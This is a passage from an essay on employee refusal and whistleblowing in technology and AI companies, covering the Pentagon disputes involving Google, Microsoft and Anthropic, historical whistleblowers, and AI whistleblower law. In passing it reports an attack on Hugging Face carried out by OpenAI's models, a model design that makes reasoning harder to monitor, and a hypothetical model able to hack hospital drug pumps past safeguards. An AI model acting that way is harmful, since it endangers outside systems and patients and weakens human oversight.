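The protest had a larger effect on Google. In October 2018 the company dropped out of the bidding for a $10 billion Pentagon cloud contract, partly because it could not be sure the work would fit its new principles. It kept the ban on weapons for more than six years.

### Microsoft and Unit 8200

Microsoft also partly gave way, in 2025, but its staff had help from journalists. A staff group called No Azure for Apartheid had been protesting against the company's Israeli military contracts for more than a year. In August *The Guardian* and two partner publications reported that Unit 8200, an Israeli military surveillance unit, was storing recordings of huge numbers of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's cloud. That month protesters occupied the office of Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, and the company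 dismissed several employees.

On 25 September Smith told staff that Microsoft had disabled some of the unit's cloud storage and AI services. He said the company did not provide technology for the mass surveillance of civilians, and credited *The Guardian*'s reporting. Microsoft's other work for the Israeli military continued. The unit had reportedly moved its data soon after the first article appeared and planned to use Amazon instead. If so, this is one of the cases where the work moved to another supplier.

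Employees probably contributed more through what they disclosed than through the sit-ins. In May, Microsoft reviewed its Israeli contracts, partly because of employees' concerns, and said it had found no evidence that anyone had used its technology to harm people in Gaza. The August articles, which relied partly on leaked documents and sources inside Microsoft, supplied evidence of a specific use that broke the company's own rules.

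### Anthropic refuses as a company

A company can refuse on behalf of everyone who works there, including people willing to do the work. Anthropic did this in February 2026. *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War*, a ruling by the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California on 27 August 2026, describes how the dispute developed. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's model, Claude, since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon awarded the company an agreement worth up to $200 million. That autumn the Pentagon asked the company to replace its usage restrictions with permission for "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of the restrictions but kept its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare.

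Anthropic argued that Claude was not reliable enough to choose whom to kill, and that surveillance law predated what AI could do with personal data. On 24 February the Secretary of War, Pete Hegseth, told Anthropic's executives that their concerns were understandable, but that he had many other vendors who had never raised them. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied that the company could not "in good conscience" do so. He had repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

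President Trump then told every federal agency to stop using Claude. Hegseth declared Anthropic a "supply-chain risk", a label meant for suppliers that might sabotage military systems. The government had previously used it only against foreign companies. He also barred military contractors from doing any business with Anthropic, even work unrelated to defence.

Anthropic filed two lawsuits on 9 March because Hegseth had relied on two different laws. In California, Judge Rita Lin suspended the ban later that month, but the Pentagon's technology chief said it still stood, according to The Next Web's *US judge strikes down Pentagon blacklist of Anthropic as illegal retaliation*. In August she ruled for Anthropic on nearly all its claims. She said the Pentagon could choose its suppliers, but found that it had punished Anthropic for criticising the government. Anthropic could not view, change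 or switch off the models it had delivered to the military, so there was little support for the claim that it might sabotage them. The day after Hegseth formally designated the company a risk, one of his senior officials had even emailed Amodei about a draft contract and said they were "very close here".

The other court, the D.C. Circuit, reached the opposite result in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, decided on 25 September 2026. Two of the three judges found that the Pentagon had good grounds for its decision. Anthropic trains some of its restrictions into Claude, and these had stopped it from doing tasks that government users requested. A dispute about an overseas operation had also left the Pentagon unsure whether Claude would work when needed. The judges rejected the free-speech claim because they concluded that the government had excluded Anthropic for refusing a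 contract term, not for its opinions.

Judge Lin had considered some of the same incidents and found them less convincing. The refused tasks that government lawyers repeatedly cited came from a health agency using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, and Anthropic had worked to fix the problem. Amodei had also told the Pentagon that he did not object to the overseas operation. But the D.C. judges applied a different law and gave the Pentagon more benefit of the doubt. Huamani (2026) reported in *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* that their decision lets the Pentagon keep removing Claude from its systems and barring it from defence work.

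On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, according to Clearinghouse's litigation summary, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The case was still open in late November. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thought a rehearing likely because the court had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. For now, a company that refuses a military contract on moral grounds risks losing much more than that contract.

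### A letter from two companies, and OpenAI's terms

Engineers at rival companies saw that Anthropic's refusal would achieve little if their own employers took its place. In the last week of February, staff at Google and OpenAI published a letter, "We will not be divided", asking both companies' leaders to "stand together" and refuse to let the military use their models for domestic mass surveillance or for killing people without human oversight. The Decoder's *Google Deepmind and OpenAI employees demand Anthropic-style red lines* counted about 175 signatures from Google and nearly 50 from OpenAI early on. About 900 people eventually signed, roughly 800 of them from Google.

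The letter was meant to answer the replacement argument by getting every likely replacement to refuse as well. It failed within days. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had told employees that he was working on a Pentagon contract with the same limits Anthropic wanted. Hours after Anthropic's talks collapsed, OpenAI signed an agreement that allowed all lawful uses but stated limits on domestic mass surveillance, autonomous weapons and high-stakes automated decisions. Amodei called its safeguards "safety theater".

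Customers boycotted ChatGPT over the deal, and many OpenAI employees objected to it. Caitlin Kalinowski, who led OpenAI's hardware and robotics work, resigned, saying that surveillance without a judge's oversight and killing without human authorisation "deserved more deliberation than they got". Altman apologised for the deal, which he said looked "sloppy and opportunistic", and promised to renegotiate parts of it. In March OpenAI published added wording under which the military would not intentionally use the company's models for domestic surveillance of Americans.

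Charlie Bullock, a researcher at the Institute for Law & AI, told Nolan that OpenAI's contract seemed to contain a real guarantee against some kinds of mass domestic surveillance. He cautioned that OpenAI had published only a small part of the contract and that other clauses might undermine the guarantee. If the guarantee holds, OpenAI's work continued on changed terms. No one can separate the employees' influence on that change from the influence of the customers who left, and the customers may have worried Altman more.

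More than 30 people from OpenAI and Google DeepMind also filed a court brief supporting Anthropic. They argued that punishing a leading American AI company would harm the whole industry. Someone who wanted no limits on military AI could also accept that argument.

### Google in 2018 and 2026

Google's agreement with the Pentagon in April 2026 is a useful comparison with Maven because the employer, the customer and the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, were the same. In a protest letter, employees asked Google to reject all classified work because the company could not see or stop harmful uses on an isolated network. The signatories included more than 20 directors and vice-presidents. About a third withheld their names for fear of retaliation, according to The Next Web.

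| | 2018 | 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The work | AI to analyse drone footage | Gemini on classified networks, for any lawful purpose |
| What staff asked for | Google to cancel the contract | Google to refuse a contract it was negotiating |
| Signatures | About 4,000 | Nearly 600, later about 1,000 |
| Share of all employees | About 5% | About 0.5% |
| Company policy on weapons | No published ban until the protest | Ban withdrawn in February 2025 |
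| What happened to companies that refused | Public criticism | Anthropic's exclusion from defence work |
| Result | Google did not renew | Google signed and has not reversed its decision |

The shares are rough estimates based on the headcount of Google's parent company, which more than doubled between the two protests. The figure of 1,000 signatures comes from one anonymous DeepMind researcher who spoke to Nolan.

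Current and former employees told Nolan that layoffs had weakened their bargaining power, and that the companies hoped AI might replace engineers. This probably made some people afraid to sign. But about 800 Google employees had signed the joint letter with OpenAI's staff weeks earlier, in the same job market. Layoffs also don't prevent a company from giving in to its employees, since Microsoft had cut about 15,000 jobs in 2025 before it withdrew services from Unit 8200.

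The 2026 letter probably also got fewer signatures because Google had closed internal forums after the Maven protest. More signatures might not have changed the decision, since senior people had already signed and Pichai went ahead anyway.

Other companies were ready to take over Maven in 2018, and in 2026, as Google's leaders could point out, OpenAI and xAI had already accepted similar terms. Google was almost as easy to replace in 2018 as in 2026, so the existence of replacements cannot be the main reason for the different results. But refusing had become more expensive. Maven was worth only a few million dollars at first, though some managers hoped it would grow. By 2026 Google shared a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $9 billion with three other companies.

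The government's treatment of Anthropic must have worried Google too. By the time Google signed, Judge Lin had suspended one of the two measures against Anthropic, but the D.C. court had refused on 8 April to suspend the other. Refusing to sign could have cost Google far more than one contract. But government pressure explains only part of what the company did. Google won its share of the cloud contract in December 2022 and dropped its weapons pledge a year before Hegseth threatened anyone, so its leaders wanted military work before they had reason to fear refusing it. OpenAI faced the same government and seems to have obtained a firmer limit on surveillance. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, of the Centre for the Future of Intelligence, told Nolan that Google's terms appeared "strictly weaker".

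The best explanation seems to me to be that Google's leaders changed what they wanted. In 2018 they had not settled on a policy for military AI, and a petition could still influence it. By 2026 they had chosen one and spent years preparing for it. The timing also helped the staff in 2018, because Maven was due to expire and managers could end it by doing nothing. In 2026 managers would have had to turn down a deal they were about to sign. Still, several things changed at once, and two cases are not enough to separate their effects. Minutes or emails from the weeks before each decision would be much better evidence.

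### A union at DeepMind

Some DeepMind employees in London now want a permanent organisation that does not have to gather signatures for each new contract. They asked the Communication Workers Union and Unite to represent them, partly because of Google's work for the Israeli military. After talks with the company failed, the unions applied on 12 November 2026 to the Central Arbitration Committee, the British body that handles such disputes. According to Bot Mutiny's *Google DeepMind Staff Seek UK Union Ballot* (2026), they asked it to confirm they had enough support for a ballot. A union official said that management treated the talks as "an administrative box-ticking exercise". Google DeepMind replied that it had acted in good faith and listened to employees on both sides.

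The ballot, which would cover an estimated 1,000 to 1,200 staff, had still not taken place by 1 December. Organisers told Steinhorn (2026), in *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage*, that they wanted the right to refuse projects on ethical grounds, especially technology that lets armed forces automate killing without limits. *Google opens its UK offices to union recruiters* (Stan, 2026) explains that another union, Prospect, can now recruit inside Google's British offices because a new law gave unions a right to enter workplaces.

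Winning the ballot would not give DeepMind staff the right to refuse work. When a British union wins recognition this way, the employer has to negotiate over pay, hours and holidays, but can decline to discuss which customers it serves. British law also protects strikes over working conditions much better than strikes over politics. Even if Google agreed to let individuals opt out, this would affect military projects only if many members with scarce skills opted out together.

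In 1974 union members at a Rolls-Royce factory in East Kilbride, Scotland, refused to service jet engines belonging to the Chilean air force, which had helped overthrow the country's elected president the year before. The workers were hard to replace because other union members would not touch the engines either. The engines sat in crates outside the factory for about four years, until someone took them away at night. The refusal delayed the repairs, but Chile could still fly its other aircraft.

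### The reply from governments and executives

Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power" over military operations, and said the president and the American people, not "unelected tech executives", would decide the future of the armed forces. Adenauer had made a similar point about physicists. Altman, whose company had just signed its own contract, said it was bad for society when companies abandoned democratic norms because they disliked who was in power.

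This objection applies with some force to the joint letter. If every capable supplier had followed it, a few hundred engineers and a handful of executives would have stopped an elected government from using AI in ways that the law allowed. A contract that restricts how a government uses a product it has bought also interferes more than a refusal to sell. A defence official claimed that Anthropic had at one point expected the Pentagon to phone for permission if it needed an exception during an operation, which a general would understandably reject.

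But if Hegseth had as many other suppliers as he told Anthropic, the company had no veto. It could decide only whether to sell its own product, and Amodei accepted that the Pentagon made the military decisions. The eighteen German physicists likewise refused to build a bomb themselves but left the government free to look for people who would. The US government also had a more accountable option in the Defense Production Act, a law passed by Congress that in some circumstances lets the president compel companies to supply goods for national defence. Hegseth threatened to use it, but then declared the company a danger to national security instead.

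Governments and executives also warn that a careful company that refuses will be replaced by a careless one. Anthropic's case partly supports this, since the Pentagon now relies on suppliers that accepted looser terms. But Anthropic could have kept the work only by accepting those terms itself, so its restrictions would have disappeared either way. If it had stayed, the Pentagon would have kept only the benefit of its skill in testing and training models, though that might still have been very valuable. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who first ran Project Maven, wrote during the dispute that no large language model should be considered for a fully autonomous lethal weapon, according to Bloomberg. A company that agrees with him could do some good by staying, but only if the Pentagon would listen when the company said a model was not ready.

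## Whistleblowing and the law that protects it

An engineer whose managers ignore her objection, and whose colleagues will not join her in refusing the work, can still tell someone outside the company. She needs evidence that a stranger can check and a recipient with the power to act on it. The organisation may then deny everything, change what it does or retaliate against her. Each stage can take years, and the law protects only some disclosures.

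### Peter Buxtun and the Tuskegee study

In 1932 the US Public Health Service began following about 400 black men with syphilis, and about 200 without it, around Tuskegee, Alabama. Its doctors wanted to see what the untreated disease did. They told the men they were treating them for "bad blood", and withheld penicillin even after it became the standard cure in the 1940s. They published their findings in medical journals. Irwin Schatz, a doctor who read about the study there, wrote to protest in 1965. A government doctor filed his letter with a note that she did not plan to answer it.

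Peter Buxtun joined the service in San Francisco that year to interview patients with venereal disease. He overheard a colleague talking about Tuskegee and requested and received reports from the agency that ran the study, now the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). In November 1966 he wrote to the head of its venereal disease division, questioning the study's ethics. Officials called him to a meeting in Atlanta, where one of the study's doctors angrily lectured him. Buxtun left for law school and wrote again in November 1968, warning that a study using only black men was politically explosive. The CDC then consulted a panel of doctors. In February 1969 all but one favoured continuing the study, partly because they thought treating the men so late might harm them.

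In 1972 Buxtun gave his documents to Edith Lederer, a friend at the Associated Press, who passed them to her colleague Jean Heller. Heller's story appeared on 25 July, and the government ended the study in November. Buxtun testified at congressional hearings, and in 1974 Congress passed a law on research ethics that led to review boards for experiments on people.

Buxtun's main evidence was the same in 1972 as in 1966, but it reached different people. His first readers ran the study, and the 1969 panel considered it a question for doctors. Newspaper readers saw it as a question about how the government treated poor black men. Public attitudes had also changed, so the same story might have achieved less in 1966. The study counts as stopped on the scale for judging refusals, though only 74 of the untreated men were known to be still alive. Buxtun suffered little for speaking out, mostly because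 he had left the service five years earlier.

### Vladimir Pasechnik's defection

Vladimir Pasechnik ran an institute in Leningrad that belonged to Biopreparat, the secret Soviet germ weapons network. No Soviet newspaper would have printed what he knew, and in October 1989 he contacted the British embassy while on a business trip to Paris. British specialists questioned him for months. He described a programme far larger than Western governments had suspected, including work on antibiotic-resistant plague. He gave most of his evidence from memory, but he knew enough technical detail for other scientists to test it.

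The British told the Americans what Pasechnik had disclosed, and in 1990 Margaret Thatcher and President Bush raised it privately with Mikhail Gorbachev. Soviet officials denied it. In January 1991 they let a British and American team visit four Biopreparat sites, but hid as much as they could. Soviet inspectors visited American sites in return that December. They included Ken Alibek, Biopreparat's deputy head, and what he saw there led him to resign.

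In 1992 the new Russian president, Boris Yeltsin, admitted that the programme had existed, and he banned it. The Soviet collapse probably did more than Pasechnik to weaken Biopreparat, and outsiders never got into the main military laboratories. But without him the two governments would have had much less to confront Moscow with. They also kept his disclosure from the public for years because they wanted Gorbachev's cooperation on other matters, which shows that a government that receives a disclosure may have its own reasons to keep quiet. Pasechnik never went home, and he died in England in 2001.

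### Richard Roll and the Horizon trial

Richard Roll worked from 2001 to 2004 for Fujitsu, which supplied the British Post Office with its Horizon accounting software. He disclosed what he learned there more than ten years later. When Horizon showed money missing from a branch, the Post Office held the sub-postmaster who ran the branch responsible, and it prosecuted hundreds of sub-postmasters for theft or false accounting. When people blamed the software, the Post Office answered, among other things, that nobody else could alter a branch's accounts without the sub-postmaster knowing.

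Roll knew this was false because his support team had logged in to branch systems remotely to fix faults. He said so in a BBC documentary in 2015, but the Post Office continued to deny it. In 2016 a group of sub-postmasters led by Alan Bates sued the Post Office. The group grew to 555, and Roll became one of its witnesses. A Fujitsu manager contradicted him in a written statement but had to correct the statement after Roll supplied more detail. In March 2019 Roll gave evidence in court, where the Post Office's lawyers could cross-examine him and the judge could compare his account with Fujitsu's records.

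In December 2019 Mr Justice Fraser found that Fujitsu staff could change branch accounts remotely and that bugs could have caused the shortfalls. Fujitsu's own log of known errors, which the claimants' expert studied, was probably as important to this result as Roll's evidence. The Post Office had settled a few days earlier for £57.75 million, most of which went on the claimants' legal costs. The Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions in April 2021, and in 2024 Parliament passed a law quashing most of the others.

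Roll's disclosure came too late to prevent the prosecutions, because the Post Office had largely stopped bringing them by 2015. It helped overturn convictions, which mattered a great deal to the people with criminal records, but he would have had to come forward in about 2004 to keep most of them out of court.

### Frances Haugen and Facebook

Before Frances Haugen left her job as a product manager at Facebook in May 2021, she photographed tens of thousands of pages of internal documents. She gave them to the *Wall Street Journal*, and her lawyers filed complaints with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates companies that sell shares to the public, arguing that Facebook had misled its investors. Securities law forbids misleading investors and protects people who report it to the SEC, while no law clearly forbade a company to run an app that made teenagers unhappy.

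One internal slide about Instagram, which Facebook owns, read, "We make body image issues worse for one in three teen girls." Facebook replied that the *Journal* had taken its research out of context. The figure referred to girls who already had such worries, and on most of the problems the researchers asked about, more teenagers said Instagram helped than said it hurt. This was a fair criticism of some headlines, and the public could weigh it more easily because Haugen had released the documents and not just her opinion of them.

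She testified to the US Senate and to British and European lawmakers. The EU's Digital Services Act of 2022 and Britain's Online Safety Act of 2023 made large platforms assess the risks they create, though officials had drafted both before she spoke. In July 2024 the US Senate passed the Kids Online Safety Act by 91 votes to 3, but the House let it lapse.

American courts have gone further than Congress. A group of state attorneys general opened an investigation in November 2021, soon after the documents appeared, and in 2023 more than 40 of them sued Meta, Facebook's parent company. In March 2026 a jury in New Mexico ordered Meta to pay $375 million for misleading users about children's safety. A day later a jury in Los Angeles found Meta and YouTube negligent towards a young woman who had used their apps since childhood, and awarded her $6 million. Meta said it would appeal. Haugen deserves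 only part of the credit, because plaintiffs' lawyers had by then obtained many more internal records through the courts and New Mexico had run its own undercover accounts, but she had shown the lawyers what kind of research to ask for.

Facebook did not sue her, and she had already left. She also told the *New York Times* that she was financially secure because she had bought cryptocurrency at the right time.

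### Who exposes fraud, and what happens to them

In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010), Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales studied 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. Of the frauds exposed by someone other than the company's management, employees exposed 17%, auditors about 10% and the SEC about 7%. Of the employees who blew the whistle and whose names became public, 82% said the company had dismissed them, pushed them into resigning or greatly changed their duties.

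Money made a difference to whether employees exposed fraud. Under the False Claims Act, people who report fraud against the US government can receive a share of the money the government recovers. In health care, where the government pays many of the bills, employees exposed 41% of the frauds, compared with 14% in other industries. The gap is large, though health care may also differ from other industries in other ways.

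All these figures come from frauds that somebody exposed. *How Pervasive Is Corporate Fraud?* (2023), by the same researchers, estimates how many stay hidden. When the accounting firm Arthur Andersen collapsed in 2002, its clients had to hire new auditors, who had strong reasons to examine the old accounts closely. From what emerged at those companies, Dyck and colleagues estimated that only about a third of corporate frauds normally surface. The hidden cases must include some in which employees spoke up and persuaded no one. Those employees may have fared worse than the people in the 2010 study, since nobody ever proved them right.

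The 82% figure could also overstate the risk for an ordinary employee, because it leaves out people who reported a problem quietly and saw their managers fix it. In a 2013 survey of American workers by the Ethics Resource Center, 21% of those who had reported misconduct said they suffered retaliation. The same organisation, under a new name, got 79% in 2020. Workplaces can hardly have changed that much in seven years, so the result must depend heavily on how researchers choose and question people. For an engineer judging her own risk, these figures matter less than whether she can stay anonymous, whether she has already left, and whether a statute covers what she plans to report.

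### Silence agreements at OpenAI

An employer can also use money to secure employees' silence in advance. Daniel Kokotajlo, who researched AI governance at OpenAI, resigned in April 2024 because he no longer trusted the company to behave responsibly as its models became more powerful. OpenAI required departing staff to promise never to criticise it, or risk losing equity they had already earned. Kokotajlo refused to sign, although his equity was worth nearly $2 million, according to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026).

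The news site Vox revealed the agreements in May. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity and that the clause embarrassed him. OpenAI released most former employees from their promises, and Kokotajlo kept his stake. This took bad publicity, because the law gave him little help. The agreement also barred people from mentioning it, so each person who signed made it harder for the next to learn that others objected.

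In June 2024 Kokotajlo and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They wrote that broad confidentiality agreements "block us from voicing our concerns", and that ordinary whistleblower laws did not help because many of the risks they feared were not yet illegal. They asked AI companies for four commitments:

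- not to enforce agreements that forbid criticism about risks
- to let staff report concerns anonymously to the board, regulators and a suitable independent body
- to allow open criticism, as long as it protects trade secrets
- not to punish people who go public after other channels have failed

The letter, which VentureBeat reprinted in *More OpenAI researchers slam company on safety, call for right to warn*, contained no new evidence about any particular model. Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* (2024) compared the signatories with Haugen and described a familiar cycle in which a company gradually defunds a safety team until some of its members speak out. Haugen had given the public documents to debate, but readers of the letter had to trust the signatories about the danger. This was partly what the signatories were complaining about, because the evidence they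 might have produced was confidential.

OpenAI replied that it was proud of its safety record and agreed that rigorous debate was crucial. It also pointed to its anonymous "integrity hotline" and a new safety committee, according to Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024). A hotline that sends reports to the company does not meet the request for an independent recipient.

In July, OpenAI whistleblowers wrote to the SEC that they had filed a complaint about the company's severance and nondisclosure terms, which they considered illegally restrictive. *Senator joins growing calls for OpenAI to prove it's not silencing staff* (Press Herald, 2024) reported that Senator Chuck Grassley took up the matter. SEC rules forbid companies to obstruct people who want to report securities violations, so in this case the whistleblowers could allege a breach of law. In a *Letter to OpenAI* released by Senator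 Schatz's office, other senators noted that OpenAI's code of conduct required its suppliers to have strict non-retaliation policies and a channel for whistleblowers, and asked whether the company followed the same practices itself.

### OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers

On 1 October 2026 OpenAI dismissed Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, who all worked on safety. Korbak and Balesni had helped investigate the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's models. Korbak was also the technical contact for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models and that OpenAI had asked to audit the incident.

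The company's investigation reportedly began after *The Information*, a technology news site, published an article on 1 September about the design of OpenAI's Astra model. The design was said to improve performance but make the model's reasoning harder for people to read. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026), which draws on the *Wall Street Journal*, reports that OpenAI's security team called in the three researchers and asked them to unlock their personal phones. The team reportedly found that some of them had been sending disappearing messages to Ryan Greenblatt, an outside AI safety researcher, on Signal, an encrypted app. OpenAI suspected they had passed him details of its model designs.

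OpenAI said publicly that the three "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". It told Forlini (*Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, 2026) that it had found a pattern of misconduct, but it did not specify the violations. It denied that the dismissals were about safety concerns or speaking out.

The researchers deny giving *The Information* their concerns about Astra or sharing confidential information with anyone outside the company. Korbak says OpenAI told him, though not in writing, that he was dismissed over how he had communicated with METR, which was his job. Wang says the company accused her of opening an executive's email. She says OpenAI had given her access for recruiting, and that she had asked IT to remove it when she no longer needed it. Balesni worked with other companies on keeping AI systems' reasoning open to monitoring.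 He believes OpenAI fired them for putting safety before its near-term interests, and their joint letter says he removed sensitive details from material before sharing it, as ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reported.

Both accounts could be partly true. An employee can break a rule on confidential information while trying to make a model safer, and an employer can enforce a rule more strictly against someone it finds troublesome. The use of disappearing messages proves little, because people use them both to hide leaks and to keep ordinary conversations private. Their deletion also removed what would have been the best evidence for either side. OpenAI could still resolve much of the dispute by showing an independent investigator which rule each researcher broke and whether it had dismissed other staff for similar breaches.

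OpenAI fired Leopold Aschenbrenner in April 2024 over an alleged leak. He said he had shared only a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers. In an account Zvi quotes in *OpenAI #8*, he says he had already received an official warning for sending the board a memo about poor security, and that OpenAI told him the memo was why it was firing him rather than just warning him again.

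On 29 October, twenty House Democrats, led by Greg Casar of Texas, called the three researchers "apparent whistleblowers" and sent Altman 11 sets of questions about their dismissal. As Constantin reported in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (2026), the lawmakers also complained that OpenAI's reply to an earlier letter had left out the employees' warnings before the Hugging Face attack. They had learned of those warnings from the *New York Times*.

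"Whistleblowers" may not be the right word. Korbak's contact with METR was authorised, at least in principle, and Greenblatt had no power to make OpenAI do anything. But whatever the three had done, the effect on their former colleagues may be much the same. If staff do not know which conversations got people fired, the safest course is to avoid outside safety researchers altogether.

### Why most laws protect only reports of illegality

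The United States has no general whistleblower law for private-sector employees. A company can usually dismiss an employee for any reason the law doesn't forbid, so a whistleblower needs a statute that covers both what she reported and whom she told. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 covers reports of fraud and securities violations at listed companies. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 added rewards and stronger remedies for people who report securities violations to the SEC. California's general whistleblower law covers employees who reasonably believe they are reporting a breach of the law. All three laws can protect employees who turn out to be mistaken, but only if they believed they were reporting a breach of some rule.

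Legislators had good reason to tie protection to breaches of written rules. A judge can compare what a company did with a written rule, but is badly placed to decide whether an AI model is too dangerous to release. This approach works poorly when a technology is newer than the rules for it. Sayidali and colleagues imagine an OpenAI employee who foresaw the Hugging Face attack and warned a government body. Because running a test that might go wrong is not a crime, it is unclear whether existing law would have protected her.

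The rules on trade secrets have the same gap. A 2016 federal law gives immunity to people who disclose a trade secret in confidence to an official or a lawyer, but only if they are reporting a suspected violation of law.

Some statutes do protect people who report dangers that break no law. New York protects private employees who report such dangers, and British law protects workers who report what they reasonably believe is a risk to somebody's health or safety. The US Whistleblower Protection Act covers federal employees who disclose a "substantial and specific danger" to public health or safety. The best-known case on this phrase involves Teresa Chambers, the chief of the US Park Police, who told the *Washington Post* in 2003 that staff shortages were making parks and roads less safe. The government fired her. A federal appeals court considered how likely the harm was, how soon it might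 happen and how bad it would be, and in 2010 it found her disclosures about public safety protected. She got her job back in 2011, more than seven years after the interview.

### The new AI laws

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, is the first American state law with protections written for staff at the most advanced AI companies. It covers employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of serious safety incidents. They may report to the state attorney general, a federal authority, their manager or a colleague with authority to investigate. To be protected, they must reasonably believe that the company has broken SB 53 or that its work poses a "specific and substantial danger" resulting from a catastrophic risk.

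The law defines a catastrophic risk as a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. In that incident, the model must give expert help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, escape its developer's or user's control, or commit a cyberattack or a serious crime with no meaningful human oversight. Lawful activity by the federal government doesn't count. This part of the law therefore doesn't help a Google engineer worried about lawful military uses of Gemini, even if she thinks those uses could kill many people.

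If an employee shows that her report contributed to her dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway. The three OpenAI researchers would want this kind of rule, but the law would not protect their conversations with METR and Greenblatt, who are not on the list of recipients. It might protect anything the researchers said to their own managers about a catastrophic risk.

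In May 2025 Senator Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which would apply nationwide. It adopts the "substantial and specific danger" standard, applies it to public health, public safety and national security, and sets no minimum number of deaths. It would also stop companies from forcing whistleblower disputes into private arbitration. In June 2026 Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly the same protections, for contractors as well as employees, as an amendment to the annual defence bill. A separate bipartisan draft, the Great American AI Act, contains its own version of these protections.

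The defence bill is a good place for the whistleblower amendment because Congress passes one every year, but filing an amendment does not add it to the bill. By mid-October the full House had passed its version, and the Senate's armed services committee had approved another, according to Cooper and Burke's *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate* (2026). The two chambers have to agree on a single text before the president can sign it. In early December 2026 the amendment was still a proposal and had no legal force.

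The European Union's 2019 Whistleblower Directive protects people who report breaches of EU law in certain fields, and since August 2026 it has covered breaches of the AI Act. That act requires companies that make the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks", meaning large-scale harm to things such as public health and safety. A danger that would be lawful in most of the United States can therefore be a breach of the law in Europe. The directive also covers contractors and former staff. If a person shows that she made a report and was then harmed, her employer has to prove that the report was not the reason.

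### One disclosure under four laws

Suppose an engineer in San Francisco tests models for a large AI company. She finds that a model due for release in a week can, without human help, break into the software that runs drug pumps in one group of hospitals. The company's safeguards miss a third of her attempts. She thinks an attack might seriously injure 20 patients. Her managers consider this unlikely and keep to the release date, as the law allows. She sends her test results to a federal cybersecurity agency, and the company fires her for mishandling confidential information.

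| Law | Is her disclosure protected? | What would change the answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| California's general whistleblower law | Probably not, because she isn't reporting a breach of the law | Evidence that the company had lied to investors or customers about its tests |
| SB 53 | Probably not, because 20 injuries are too few | A risk to more than 50 patients, or a breach of the safety framework that SB 53 makes the company publish |
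| AI Whistleblower Protection Act, if Congress passed it | Probably, since the flaw, the victims and the date are all specific | A vaguer fear that the model might one day be dangerous |
| EU rules, if she worked in Paris and told the EU's AI Office | Probably, if she reasonably believed the company was breaching the AI Act | Harm too local to count as a systemic risk |

Whether SB 53 protects the engineer depends on how many patients are at risk, which she can hardly know. A flaw in one hospital group's pumps might also exist in those of a hundred other groups. The threshold gives her a reason to estimate the harm on the high side, which is a bad incentive for someone whose value lies in being accurate. It also gives her a reason to wait until she is sure the danger is catastrophic, when an earlier warning would be more useful.

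Even a risk to 80 patients might not qualify under SB 53 if a criminal had to direct the attack step by step, because the law's clause on cyberattacks applies only when the model acts without meaningful human oversight. The federal bill has no such condition.

Telling a newspaper would leave her in a weaker position, because neither SB 53 nor the federal bill lists journalists as recipients of protected disclosures. The EU directive protects public disclosure if the authorities fail to act in time, normally within three months, or if the danger is imminent. With a week until the release, an engineer in Paris would have a reasonable case for going straight to the press.

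### The case for confidentiality

Employers have strong reasons to keep such information secret. If the engineer's test results leaked, criminals could learn from them how to attack the pumps. A full description of a new model's design could help a foreign government or a competitor with weaker safeguards copy it. AI companies also have reason to fear spying. Weeks before OpenAI dismissed the three researchers, police arrested one of its engineers, a Saudi national, for allegedly bugging a room where executives met, according to Free Press Journal. A security team that finds disappearing messages about model designs cannot assume that the sender means well.

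An engineer can also be wrong. If her managers have heard her evidence and have better evidence of their own, an outside complaint may needlessly delay a useful product. An employee who expects to be fired for poor work could also make a safety complaint to protect herself. Sayidali and colleagues describe the opposite problem, in which an employer could retaliate against someone and give another reason for firing her. In January 2026 OpenAI fired a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a risky product launch. The company said it fired her for sexual discrimination against a male colleague, which she denies, and people in her position can hardly ever prove retaliation.

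Limiting who may receive a disclosure meets many of these concerns. A company's secrets are much safer with a government agency than in a newspaper, and an agency can ask the managers for their side before it acts. A law that sets such limits also answers the democratic objection to whistleblowing, since elected legislators have decided which secrets an employee may reveal and to whom. But the agency's staff must be able to understand a technical warning and be willing to hear it. A Public Health Service employee reported concerns about the Tuskegee study to the government officials responsible for it, and they did not stop it. The EU directive protects people who go public after the authorities fail to act, while SB 53 and the federal bill do not.
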